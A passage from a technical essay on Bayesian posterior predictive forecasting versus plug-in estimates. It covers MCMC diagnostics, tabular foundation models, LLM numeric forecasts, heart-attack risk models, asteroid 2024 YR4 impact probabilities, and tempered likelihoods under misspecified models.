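MacKay's formula is very accurate for moderate risks but overstates the adjustment for the rarest event by about half. In Sadatsafavi and Riley's heart-attack simulations, its predictions performed almost identically to those from quadrature, and occasionally slightly better. For Sam, under a flat prior, quadrature raised the plug-in risk from 3.2 to 3.6 per cent, and MacKay's formula raised it to 3.7 per cent. Sadatsafavi and Riley also tried fitting a second logistic equation to the averaged risks, so that doctors could use a single set of coefficients, but this generally reduced performance somewhat.

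Neither formula can correct a bell curve that approximates the posterior poorly. In the example with one death among ten patients, both give about 14 per cent, and adding quadrature points only brings the answer closer to the wrong average. Under a ridge prior, Sam's risk was 4.8 per cent by quadrature and 4.2 per cent by full sampling, while the plug-in value was 4.4 per cent. The two ridge models handled the penalty differently, so the approximation may not explain the whole gap between quadrature and sampling. But that gap is larger than the adjustment quadrature was meant to compute.

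### Drawing from the posterior

Simulating outcomes from posterior draws is a Monte Carlo method that works with almost any model. The average of the simulated outcomes estimates the predictive mean, and the middle 95 per cent of them span a 95 per cent prediction interval.

The hard part is drawing from a posterior that has no standard shape. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does this with a random walk. In its simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, each step has three parts:

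1. Propose a random move from the current value w to a nearby value w′.
2. Divide prior times likelihood at w′ by prior times likelihood at w.
3. Move if the ratio is at least one. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, and count w again if the walk stays put.

The denominator in Bayes' theorem, p(D), does not appear in the ratio, so there is no need to calculate it. Over a long enough run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

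It is hard to know how long these algorithms must run. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, warn that their behaviour in a finite run can be "almost arbitrarily bad". They recommend running at least four chains from widely different starting points and comparing them with a statistic called R̂. In its traditional form, R̂ is the standard deviation of all the draws together divided by the typical standard deviation within a chain. It is close to one when the chains agree.

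The traditional R̂ misses some failures. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains, one with a third of the variance of the others, and R̂ didn't reveal the problem because the chains had similar averages. Their version replaces the draws with their ranks and also compares how far the draws lie from the median, which exposes a chain that is too narrow. They use a sample only if R̂ is below 1.01, a much stricter limit than the customary 1.1.

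Successive draws resemble each other, so 4,000 of them may contain only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. This equivalent number is called the effective sample size, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend that it exceed 400. That is enough to estimate the simulation error, but the error may not be small. With 400 effective draws, an estimate of the 66 per cent chance that the parabola opens upwards has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Intervals need a separate check of the tails, because chains often mix more slowly there than in the centre.

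### How to miss half the answer

Both the Laplace approximation and MCMC can fail on the parabola posterior, even though it has only one unknown. With the invented readings, the peaks at 0.99 and −0.98 each have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the density halfway between them is about 10²¹ times lower than at the taller peak.

A Laplace approximation at the taller peak describes the upward parabola almost perfectly but gives practically no probability to the downward one, which has a 34 per cent chance of being right. The curvature at one peak contains no information about the other. Starting the search from several places would reveal the second peak. The analyst could then fit a bell curve at each peak and weight each curve by the height of its peak times the width, which here gives almost exactly the right answer.

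A Metropolis walk with steps of about 0.2 has the same problem. If it starts at a positive w, it settles around 0.99 and will practically never cross to the other peak. Its draws look stable, and the effective sample size calculated from this chain alone may be in the thousands.

Running four chains usually reveals the failure. With two chains at each peak, the traditional R̂ is about 10 and the rank-based version about 1.7. But if each chain is equally likely to start on either side, all four end up at the same peak one time in eight, and every check then passes. With eight chains, this happens less than 1 per cent of the time. No statistic computed from the draws can detect a peak that none of the chains has visited. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version that checks each part of the distribution separately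 and detects some failures that other versions miss, but it still describes diagnosing convergence as "an essentially unsolved problem".

Pooling the stuck chains doesn't repair the forecast either, because the share of chains at each peak depends on where they started, not on the posterior. Two chains at each peak would give a 50 per cent chance of an upward parabola, and a three-to-one split would give 75 or 25 per cent. Occasionally proposing to reverse the sign of w would fix the walk by letting it jump between the peaks with the right frequency. This works because we know where the other peak is, which we rarely do in a problem with many unknowns.

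### Networks trained on simulated data

Another approach does nearly all of the computation before the data arrive. For the parabola, we could draw w from the experimenters' recipe, simulate four dots and a fifth reading at x = 2, and repeat this millions of times. We would then train a neural network to predict the fifth reading from the four dots, scoring its forecasts by the log score. By Aitchison's theorem, the forecast with the best average score is the posterior predictive distribution for that recipe. With enough flexibility and training, the network's forecast should therefore come close to that distribution, without computing a posterior for w.

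Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, used this idea to build TabPFN, a network for data arranged in rows and columns. They trained it on about 100 million artificial tables generated from random networks of causes and effects. Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards. The trained network can predict the missing outcomes in a new table in a few seconds, without further training. It assigns a probability to each of many small ranges of the outcome, so its forecast can have more than one peak.

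Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real data sets with at most 10,000 rows. On a scale where the best method for each data set scores 1 and the worst 0, TabPFN averaged 0.94 at classification without tuning, against 0.75 for CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. With half the training rows, TabPFN did as well as CatBoost with all of them. These scores measure the accuracy of rankings and single values, so they do not show how closely the network approximates a posterior.

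Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives more direct evidence on full distributions. The company tested the model on a benchmark of 101 data sets with up to 3,000 rows. On the benchmark's main score, forecasts do better when they put more probability near the actual outcome. TabPFN-3.5 had the best average rank of 53 methods. It beat its predecessor, described in *TabPFN-3* (2026), on 85 of the data sets, but the median improvement was only 1.3 per cent.

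On 36 data sets with 500 to 10,000 training rows, TabPFN-3.5's rating implies that it would beat the best tuned conventional method in nearly nine comparisons out of ten. An enhanced version of TabFM, a similar network described in Google Research's *Introducing TabFM*, rated slightly higher, but the difference was well within the margin of error. However, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found that older methods did equally well. Prior Labs also found that TabPFN-3.5 matched but did not beat the best conventional methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows when the test cases came from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital.

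"Small data" in these tests means hundreds or thousands of rows, so they are weak evidence of how well TabPFN predicts from four dots. The network's prior also comes from its artificial training tables, so it won't reflect that w is near +1 or −1 unless someone trains the network further on such parabolas. No equivalent of R̂ shows when a new problem is unlike the training tables, so users have to test the forecasts on held-out or simulated outcomes.

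### Language models and the plug-in

Language models can also continue a list of numbers, although nobody trained them specifically to imitate a posterior. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of x and y values from noisy lines and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to the next digit. The researchers compared these probabilities with a Bayesian prediction and with a least-squares plug-in prediction that used the same noise level.

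With four pairs, the smaller model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.54 nats from the Bayesian prediction and 0.99 nats from the plug-in prediction, and they were closer to the Bayesian one in 95 per cent of cases. With 16 pairs, the divergences were 0.33 and 0.43 nats. A smaller gap is expected when the two reference predictions become more alike.

The two references had nearly the same centre and differed mainly in width, so the result shows that the models' forecasts are wider than the plug-in forecast, as a classical prediction interval would also be. The models' forecasts tended to be wider where the Bayesian forecasts were wider, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83, so the models were not just widening every forecast indiscriminately. But a divergence of 0.54 nats is large, and the models' probabilities changed when the same examples appeared in a different order, which cannot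 happen with an exact posterior for independent readings.

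## How the advantage changes with the amount of data and the noise

We know both the prior and the noise in the parabola problem, so we can calculate exactly how the posterior's advantage over least squares changes as the data get better or worse. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted height at x = 2 over many parabolas drawn from the prior. We added the lowest noise level to the three that Jegminat and colleagues used. The ridge column uses the best fixed amount of shrinkage towards zero at each noise level.

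| Noise σ | Least squares | Ridge | Posterior mean | Least-squares error divided by posterior-mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 1.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

A solver who ignored the dots and always answered zero would have a typical error of 4.0.

As the noise increases, the advantage rises, falls and rises again. The posterior mean's error has two sources. One is uncertainty about the parabola's exact height once its direction is known. The prior limits this part of the error to 0.40, and it is already 0.37 at σ = 0.03. The other is uncertainty about the direction, where the two possible answers are about 8 apart.

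At σ = 0.03 the standard error of ŵ is 0.23, small enough for the four dots to settle the direction almost every time. The posterior does so well here because the prior can then narrow w to within about 0.1. At σ = 0.1 the standard error is 0.78, close to the distance from zero to either centre, so the dots often leave the direction in doubt. This doubt causes 97 per cent of the posterior mean's squared error. Between these two noise levels the least-squares error grows by a factor of 3.3 and the posterior mean's by nearly six. The ratio of the least-squares error to the posterior mean's peaks at about 2.9 near σ = 0.04 and falls to about 1.4 near σ = 0.1. It then rises without limit, because the least-squares error keeps growing with the noise while the posterior mean's can never exceed 4.0.

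The large ratio at the highest noise level mostly reflects how badly least squares does, since the dots reduce the squared error by only 9 per cent compared with using the prior alone. Least squares fits the dots without allowing for their noise, and above σ ≈ 0.13 it is worse than always answering zero. At the highest noise level, the ridge estimate matches the posterior mean to two decimal places, so by this measure all the gain comes from shrinkage. Knowing that w is near +1 or −1 helps most at σ = 0.03, where ridge regression barely improves on least squares.

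These errors measure only the accuracy of the forecast's centre. A plug-in interval for a new reading is far too narrow even at σ = 0.003, but this matters only if an error of 0.09 in a height of 4 is important for the application.

The table also shows the effect of changing the amount of data, because if σ is known, m sets of four dots at the same positions are as informative as one set with noise σ/√m. Moving from the σ = 0.1 row to the σ = 0.03 row therefore takes about 44 dots in total, and moving there from the σ = 0.4 row takes about 711. To match what the posterior mean achieves with four dots, least squares would need about 26 at σ = 0.03, 8 at σ = 0.1 and 43 at σ = 0.4, but hardly more than four at σ = 0.003.

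### Why posteriors concentrate

The prior contributes one term to the log-posterior, while every independent reading adds another term to the log-likelihood. Near its peak, the log-likelihood of most well-behaved models is approximately a parabola that gets sharper as readings accumulate. For one unknown θ with maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, this gives

log p(θ | D) ≈ constant + log π(θ) − nI(θ − θ̂)²/2

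Here n is the number of readings and I is the average information per reading, or how sharply a typical reading distinguishes between nearby values of θ. The likelihood has a width of 1/√(nI), so taking four times as many readings halves it. Once the likelihood is so narrow that the prior hardly changes across it, the prior only multiplies it by a nearly constant factor. The posterior is then a bell curve centred on θ̂ with the usual standard error.

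*Finite samples inference and critical dimension for stochastically linear models* (2022) notes that the prior does not appear in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem because its influence becomes negligible as the sample grows. Proving the theorem requires a region around the estimate that is large enough to contain nearly all of the posterior but small enough for the prior to be almost constant within it. *Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors* (2010) explains that these two requirements become harder to satisfy together as the number of unknowns increases.

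The parabola example shows how slowly this can happen. Each hump of the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1. At σ = 0.003, the standard error of ŵ is 0.023, and the posterior mean lies 5 per cent of the way from ŵ to the centre of the nearer hump. At σ = 0.03, it lies 85 per cent of the way. At σ = 0.1, reducing the shift to 5 per cent would take about 4,400 dots at the original positions, even with only one unknown. A single reading at x = 2 would give as much information about w as 3,900 of those dots.

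With many unknown parameters, the sample needed for a bell curve to approximate the posterior well grows faster than the number of parameters. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, proves that a sample much larger than the square of that number is enough for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression. The best earlier condition used the cube. For eight parameters, the square is 64 and the cube is 512. But neither is a safe minimum for a particular analysis, because Katsevich's bound also contains a coefficient that depends on the model, and Panov and Spokoiny (2013), in *Finite Sample Bernstein – von Mises Theorem*, describe a model in which the approximation fails when the sample is only about as large as the cube.

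### When plug-in and averaged forecasts agree

If the posterior shrinks to a narrow peak around the estimate, averaging over it should give almost the same forecast as plugging in the estimate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. They use tempering, which means raising the likelihood to a power τ before applying Bayes' theorem. Some statisticians do this to make inference more robust when the model is wrong. A τ of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, very large values give the plug-in forecast, and values near zero give a forecast from the prior alone.

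Their theorem concerns the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. With high probability, the distance between the plug-in and averaged forecasts is at most

2 × max(ε + e, ν)

where ε measures how widely the posterior spreads around the best parameter value, ν measures how far the plug-in estimate is from that value, and e is a term that vanishes quickly. All three go to zero as the sample grows. The result holds for every τ between any two fixed positive limits, so tuning τ to improve forecasts becomes pointless in large samples.

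The theorem requires that a small change in the parameters cause only a correspondingly small change in the forecast, and that both the posterior and the estimate converge on the best parameter value. It holds even if the model is wrong, in which case both forecasts converge on the same imperfect forecast.

The first condition allows for a constant that measures how sensitive the forecast is to the parameters, and this constant depends on leverage. For the parabola, it is about 2,000 times as large for a reading at x = 2 as for one at x = 0.3. The theorem therefore applies to both, but takes effect much later at x = 2.

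For Gaussian readings with known noise and a flat prior, we can calculate exactly how far apart the plug-in and averaged forecasts can be. When they predict another reading of the same quantity, the probabilities they give any event differ by at most 4.4 percentage points after five readings and 1.2 points after twenty. For the parabola at x = 2, the largest difference is 92 points with four dots, and reducing it to 4.4 would take about 19,500 dots at the original positions.

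After twenty readings of the same quantity, the plug-in forecast is on average about 7 percentage points from the true distribution, six times its distance from the averaged forecast. Most of the error comes from a slightly misplaced centre, which averaging over a flat prior cannot fix. McLatchie and colleagues see their results as supporting the common belief among forecasters that uncertainty about parameters matters less than uncertainty about the data and the model. That interpretation is reasonable for the samples the theorem covers, but it can't be relied on for small ones.

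They warn about this themselves with a simple counterexample. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Three tosses will all come up tails 6.4 per cent of the time, and the plug-in estimate of the chance of heads is then zero. This rules out heads on every future toss, which is the worst possible forecast for this coin. Averaging over the posterior from a flat prior would give heads a 20 per cent chance, which is still far too low, but a single head would not contradict it.

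The chance of such a run shrinks rapidly with more tosses, so it hardly affects a theorem that holds only with high probability. But the log score gives an infinite penalty when something happens that a forecast ruled out, so the plug-in's average loss is infinite for any number of tosses. When events are rare, the problem persists with much more data. If an event has a 2 per cent risk, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of 100 patients will have it, and the plug-in estimate of the next patient's risk would then be zero. In simulations with 100 yes-or-no observations, McLatchie and colleagues still found data sets for which the choice of τ affected the forecast.

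It is also hard to tell from a small sample how much averaging to do. When McLatchie and colleagues chose τ by testing forecasts on left-out readings, small samples mostly led to one of the extremes, either the prior alone or the plug-in. They also say it is unclear which hierarchical models their theorem covers. In many such models, each new group adds unknowns, so a larger sample does not necessarily provide more data for each unknown.

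### Heart-attack risk with 250, 500 and 1,000 patients

In simulations using data from real heart-attack patients, Sadatsafavi and Riley measured how the advantage shrinks as the sample grows. They drew 500 random samples at each of three sizes, with averages of about 17, 35 and 70 deaths per sample.

Besides the flat and Jeffreys priors, they tried a log-F prior and a ridge prior whose width is estimated from the data. The log-F prior gives a 95 per cent probability that a predictor multiplies the odds of death by a factor between 1/39 and 39. The table gives the net benefit for a treatment threshold of 2 per cent, first for the plug-in prediction and then for the average over the posterior. At this threshold, a perfect model would have a net benefit of about 0.27.

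| Prior | 250 patients | 500 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −0.019 → 0.022 | 0.019 → 0.032 | 0.035 → 0.038 |
| Jeffreys | 0.014 → 0.021 | 0.029 → 0.031 | 0.037 → 0.038 |
| Log-F | 0.007 → 0.024 | 0.029 → 0.032 | 0.037 → 0.038 |
| Ridge | 0.009 → 0.014 | 0.024 → 0.026 | 0.034 → 0.035 |

Averaging helped under every prior and at every sample size, but the gain varied widely. With 250 patients and a flat prior, it was equivalent to correctly selecting about 2.8 more patients for treatment in every 1,000, without any more unnecessary treatments. With 250 patients and the Jeffreys prior, the gain was about 0.5 in every 1,000. With 1,000 patients and the Jeffreys prior, it fell to about one in 18,000.

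Sadatsafavi and Riley also estimated how many patients the plug-in method would need to match the averaged predictions. The next table gives these equivalent sample sizes for treatment thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 per cent.

| Prior | 250 patients | 500 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 520, 369, 273 | 836, 639, 507 | 1,392, 1,216, 1,067 |
| Jeffreys | 327, 279, 266 | 563, 562, 568 | 1,132, 1,113, 1,134 |
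| Log-F | 401, 356, 338 | 627, 626, 624 | 1,120, 1,161, 1,157 |
| Ridge | 295, 278, 308 | 559, 580, 605 | 1,078, 1,114, 1,148 |

The figure of 520 is consistent with the net benefits. Under a flat prior, averaging with 250 patients scores 0.022, slightly more than the 0.019 that the plug-in method scores with 500. But 520 is also the result most favorable to averaging in the table, because the flat-prior plug-in is the weakest competitor. Under the Jeffreys prior, the equivalent size is 327, so averaging is equivalent to 77 extra patients instead of 270.

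Equivalent sample sizes can exaggerate the gain from averaging in large samples. Under the Jeffreys prior and a 2 per cent threshold, averaging appears equivalent to adding 132 patients to a sample of 1,000, which is more than for a sample of 250. But extra patients hardly improve the model when the sample is that large, so even a tiny gain corresponds to many of them. The estimates also depend on a curve fitted to only three sample sizes and a limiting value from the full data set. Net benefit is a better guide to whether averaging is worthwhile.

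A stricter test compares the best averaged model with the best plug-in model. With 250 patients, the best plug-in model at all three thresholds used the Jeffreys prior, and the best averaged model used the log-F prior. The averaged model's net benefit was higher by 0.010 to 0.017. With 1,000 patients, the difference was below 0.003. The averaged log-F model also beat ridge regression tuned by cross-validation, which many analysts would choose for a small sample. Choosing the best model of each type after seeing the results favours both types, so the differences are only a rough guide.

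Averaging also had the drawbacks described earlier. Its squared error was larger in small samples under the flat prior, and its predicted deaths did not match the observed deaths. The Jeffreys prior makes this mismatch worse because it also pulls risks towards 50 per cent. But averaging improved the calibration slope, which measures whether high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. This slope was far from its ideal value for the flat-prior plug-in.

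A second set of simulations used artificial patients and 81 combinations of sample size, model size and event rate. The smallest samples had 2.5 events per predictor. In these samples, at a threshold a quarter of the way up the range of true risks, averaging under the Jeffreys prior helped as much as increasing the sample to 3.9 events per predictor. At a threshold three quarters of the way up, averaging reduced net benefit under all four priors. Under the flat prior, it fell from 0.095 to 0.082, as if the sample had 2.1 events per predictor. With ten events per predictor, the loss was about 0.001.

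Sadatsafavi and Riley do not explain the loss. A likely reason is that most risks were below 50 per cent, so averaging raised them and pushed too many patients over a high threshold. But averaging itself probably did not cause the loss, because a fully sampled ridge model, which avoids the bell-curve approximation, beat the cross-validated ridge plug-in at the middle and highest thresholds for every sample size and nearly matched it at the lowest. A poor prior and a rough approximation can cancel the benefit of averaging, and both do the most damage in small samples, where averaging can help most.

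### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid about 60 metres wide, now called 2024 YR4. Astronomers soon found that it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that this probability rose from about 0.05 per cent to a peak of 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, this was the highest probability the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger. One more night of observations reduced it to 1.5 per cent, the next reduced it to 0.28 per cent, and it soon fell to 0.004 per cent.

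These probabilities start from a least-squares fit. Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley (2021), in *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*, describe the method. An orbit usually has six unknowns. Weighted least squares gives their best values and a covariance matrix, which describes a six-dimensional bell curve around the best orbit. The impact probability is the share of this bell curve taken up by orbits that hit the Earth:

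P(impact) = ∫ q(orbit) d(orbit), over all orbits that hit

where q is the density of the bell curve. This has the same form as a posterior average under a flat prior. A plug-in prediction would follow only the best-fitting orbit, so its answer would be either a certain hit or a certain miss.

After an Earth impact was ruled out, asteroid 2024 YR4 could still have hit the Moon in 2032. A lunar impact required one coordinate of the asteroid's path past the Earth to lie between −260,500 and −257,870 km. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the orbit available after the spring of 2025 put this coordinate at −269,000 ± 23,000 km. The best-fitting orbit missed the Moon, but 4.2 per cent of the bell curve lay within that range. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports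 a simulation that drew 10,000 orbits from the fitted bell curve and followed each one to 2032. In that simulation, 426 orbits, or 4.26 per cent, hit the Moon.

We can use the same numbers to see why an impact probability often rises before it collapses. Let the impact window have width W and lie a distance d from the best estimate, whose standard deviation is s. If the window is narrow compared with s,

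P(impact) ≈ (W/(s√(2π))) exp(−d²/2s²)

While s is much larger than d, better data raise the probability because they rule out distant orbits but not the dangerous ones. The probability peaks when s equals d, then falls very quickly as s shrinks further. New data also move the estimate, but if the lunar estimate had stayed at −269,000 km, the probability would have risen from 4.2 per cent to about 6.5 per cent as s fell to 9,800 km, then dropped to 3 per cent at 5,000 km and practically zero at 2,000 km.

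Forecasters knew in early February 2025 that the Earth-impact probability might keep rising. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) presented simulations of how new observations could change it, and in the worst case it passed 20 per cent. A correctly calculated probability equals the average of its possible future values, so a few large rises must balance many small falls, and a possible large rise does not mean that the current forecast is too low. If an asteroid has a 1 per cent probability of impact, the chance that this probability ever reaches 20 per cent is at most one in twenty.

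The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. The eight position measurements, each accurate to about 50 milliarcseconds, ruled out an impact with the Moon. The old orbit had predicted the asteroid's position in the sky only to within 700 milliarcseconds. The asteroid was half a standard deviation from the prediction, so the earlier uncertainty estimate looks reasonable. The new least-squares orbit put the coordinate at −280,610 ± 720 km, about 28 standard deviations from the impact window. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the centre of the Moon.

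NASA (2026) stressed that asteroid 2024 YR4 had not changed course and that the forecast had only become more precise. In the latest update, Farnocchia (2026) reports in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the asteroid cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

The asteroid's position in 2032 was a high-leverage prediction, like the parabola at x = 2. The data were never sparse by the usual count, and by May 2025 observatories had published more than 500 observations for six unknowns. But most of these covered only a few months of a four-year orbit, and the forecast had to reach almost eight years ahead. Eight positions from a later part of the orbit then reduced the uncertainty by a factor of 32.

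### A practical test

Dividing the number of observations by the number of unknowns is a reasonable first check. For a yes-or-no outcome, only observations with the rarer outcome should be counted. A sample of 250 heart-attack patients has 31 patients but only about two deaths for each of the model's eight coefficients, and the number of deaths per coefficient is a much better indication of how uncertain the model is.

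The next step is to calculate the leverage for the prediction that is needed. With known noise and a flat prior, the posterior interval is 5 per cent wider than the plug-in interval for a leverage of 0.1, 41 per cent wider for a leverage of 1, and 31 times as wide for the parabola at x = 2. For forecasts of a repeated measurement, averaging over the posterior improves the log score about as much as half an extra reading would, whether there are already five readings or twenty. For the parabola at x = 2, it improves the score as much as about 560 extra data points would.

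Non-linearity has to be checked separately because it moves the centre of the forecast. For a small risk from a logistic regression, averaging over the posterior multiplies the plug-in value by roughly exp(s²/2), where s is the standard error of the log-odds. The risk rises by 5 per cent when s = 0.3 and by 65 per cent when s = 1. Sam, the heart-attack patient from the earlier example, had a plug-in risk of 3.2 per cent under the flat prior, and the published interval implies an s of about 0.54. The formula gives 3.7 per cent, close to the reported average of 3.6. With ten times as many patients, s would fall to about 0.17, and averaging would raise the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome such as an asteroid impact is the extreme case, because it changes abruptly at the edge of the window.

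How much a prior could contribute depends on how the standard error of the estimate compares with the range of values that seemed plausible beforehand. If the standard error is a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, a Gaussian prior gets about 1 per cent of the weight and is not worth arguing over. If the two are equal, the prior gets half the weight. This comparison shows whether the prior's quality will matter, but not whether the prior is good.

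The results also suggest how much of the Bayesian calculation is necessary in each case. If high leverage is the only problem, an ordinary prediction interval is enough. If the main problem is a large standard error and the unknowns are probably small, ridge regression may give most of the gain in accuracy. Predicting a curved function of well-estimated parameters requires averaging over their uncertainty, but hardly any prior information. The parabola at σ = 0.1 requires the full posterior because it has high leverage, a large standard error and a prior with two separate peaks.

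## Checking the prediction and handling a wrong model

Aitchison's general guarantee for the posterior prediction assumes that the model is correct. If the model is misspecified, no parameter values make it true. More data still narrow the posterior, but around the parameter values that make the model least wrong.

### A straight line through curved data

Suppose the true curve is the parabola with w = 1, σ is 0.1, and an analyst fits a straight line to ten readings spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. The best line is about y = x − 0.17. It stays within 0.17 of the parabola over the range of the data, but at x = 2 the line is at 1.83 and the parabola is at 4.

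Under a flat prior, the 95 per cent interval for a new reading at x = 2 typically runs from 1.4 to 2.2. With 1,000 readings, the interval narrows to 1.6 to 2.0 and the posterior standard deviation of the line's height falls from 0.17 to 0.017, but the error is still about 2.2.

Wu and Martin (2020) explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that a wrong model's posterior generally concentrates on the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For Gaussian errors with a fixed σ, that is the value with the smallest average squared gap, so least squares and the posterior settle on the same wrong line. Averaging over the posterior can't help, because every line in the average is straight. If we add an x² term with a flat prior, the same ten readings give an interval of about 2.1 to 5.9, which is much wider but contains the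 right answer.

A correctly centred posterior can also have the wrong width. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean and assumes σ is 0.1 when it is 0.2. The posterior is centred correctly but half as wide as it should be, so its 95 per cent intervals contain the true mean only 67 per cent of the time.

### How easy data points misled Bayesian averaging

A wrong noise model can also make the central prediction worse, even without outliers. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated an outcome equal to 0.1 times the sum of four predictors, plus noise. The analyst did not know which predictors mattered and averaged over 51 models, using the first 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 50 predictors.

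In one version of the experiment, the noise variance was 1/40 for every reading, as the models assumed. In the other, a coin toss decided whether each reading was an ordinary one with a noise variance of 1/20 or an "easy" point at which all the predictors and the outcome were exactly zero. The average noise variance was still 1/40 and the true regression line was still among the candidates, so the models were wrong only in assuming constant noise.

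Over 30 runs of each version, Bayesian averaging did very well when the noise was constant. When the data included the easy points, it favoured models with far too many predictors, made poor predictions and underestimated its own errors. It recovered only with large samples, and needed even larger ones when there were 100 predictors to choose from. In a similar experiment with polynomials, removing the easy points made averaging work well again, even though those points lay exactly on the true curve.

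The trouble comes from how the likelihood counts these points. With an unknown σ, the best-fit log-likelihood of n readings is

constant − (n/2) log S

where S is the sum of squared gaps. Any set of coefficients fits the easy points perfectly as long as the intercept is zero, so they add nothing to S, but they double n. A useless predictor that reduces S by fitting the noise in the ordinary readings therefore earns twice the reward it should. Take 50 ordinary readings, 50 easy ones and 50 useless predictors. With a prior like the one in the experiment, a rough calculation gives a gain of about 100 in the log marginal likelihood from the closer fit and a penalty of about 80 for the extra coefficients. Without the easy points the gain would be only about 50, and the simple model would win.

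The log score did not reveal the problem. The many overfitted models agree where all the predictors are zero and disagree elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at those points and wide at the others. The real noise has the same pattern, which no single model on the list can reproduce. The averaged forecast therefore had a better log score than the best single model, even though its centre was badly wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression". In one run, its lead after about 90 readings was so large that it would have had a probability below one in ten trillion if the model and prior had been right.

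Like Bayesian averaging, Akaike's criterion and several forms of cross-validation had severe problems with these data. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the design to be nasty, and the effect was smaller when the easy points had a little noise. But they cite preliminary work in which de Heide found the same kind of overfitting on Seattle temperatures and London air pollution readings.

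### Raising the likelihood to a power below one

As a repair, Grünwald and van Ommen propose tempering the likelihood, which means raising it to a power τ below one. With τ = ½, n readings count as n/2. In their experiment, this exactly cancels the double reward, because the coefficients get the same likelihood as they would without the easy points.

In practice nobody knows the right power in advance. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of powers from 1 down to 1/256. For each one it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the readings so far, and adds up the loss on the next reading:

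Σᵢ ∫ −log p(yᵢ | w) p(w | y₁, ..., yᵢ₋₁) dw

It then picks the power with the smallest total. The logarithm is inside the integral, so the formula scores typical single values of w instead of the averaged forecast, and hypercompression does not improve the score. Choosing the power by the ordinary log score of the averaged forecast gave powers near 1 and did not help.

In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many readings as under constant noise, which is reasonable when half of them carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

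Grünwald and van Ommen note in their *Supplementary material* that the method's original proof needs restrictive conditions and that the chosen power depends on the order of the data, even when the order means nothing. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) proves that suitable powers work for a wider class of regressions if extreme outcomes are rare enough. But changing the power cannot correct a prior that gives too little probability to the best answer, or let a straight-line model represent a curve. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest treating a chosen power well below 1 as a sign that the model may need changing. In their experiment, a likelihood with two noise levels would address the cause directly.

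Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the power. One, by Syring and Martin, resamples the data and adjusts the power until 95 per cent intervals from the resamples contain the original estimate 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95 per cent regions or intervals in the most severe version of two problems. The first is a linear regression that assumes constant noise when the noise depends strongly on a predictor. The second is a logistic regression with the wrong curve, used to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better.

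| Method for choosing the power | Uneven noise, 100 readings | Uneven noise, 400 readings | Wrong curve, 100 patients | Wrong curve, 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

Resampling fixed the uneven-noise case, where the estimates were centred correctly and only the interval width was wrong. With the wrong curve, all four methods got worse as the data increased, because the intervals shrank around a wrong value. Replacing the logistic model with a posterior built directly from the number of misclassified patients restored coverage to 96 per cent with 400 patients, using the resampling method, but the intervals were almost three times as long. This approach had a smaller squared error than the wrong logistic model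 with 400 patients, but a larger one with 100. A wrong but simple model can therefore give the more accurate estimate when data are scarce, even though its intervals are too narrow.

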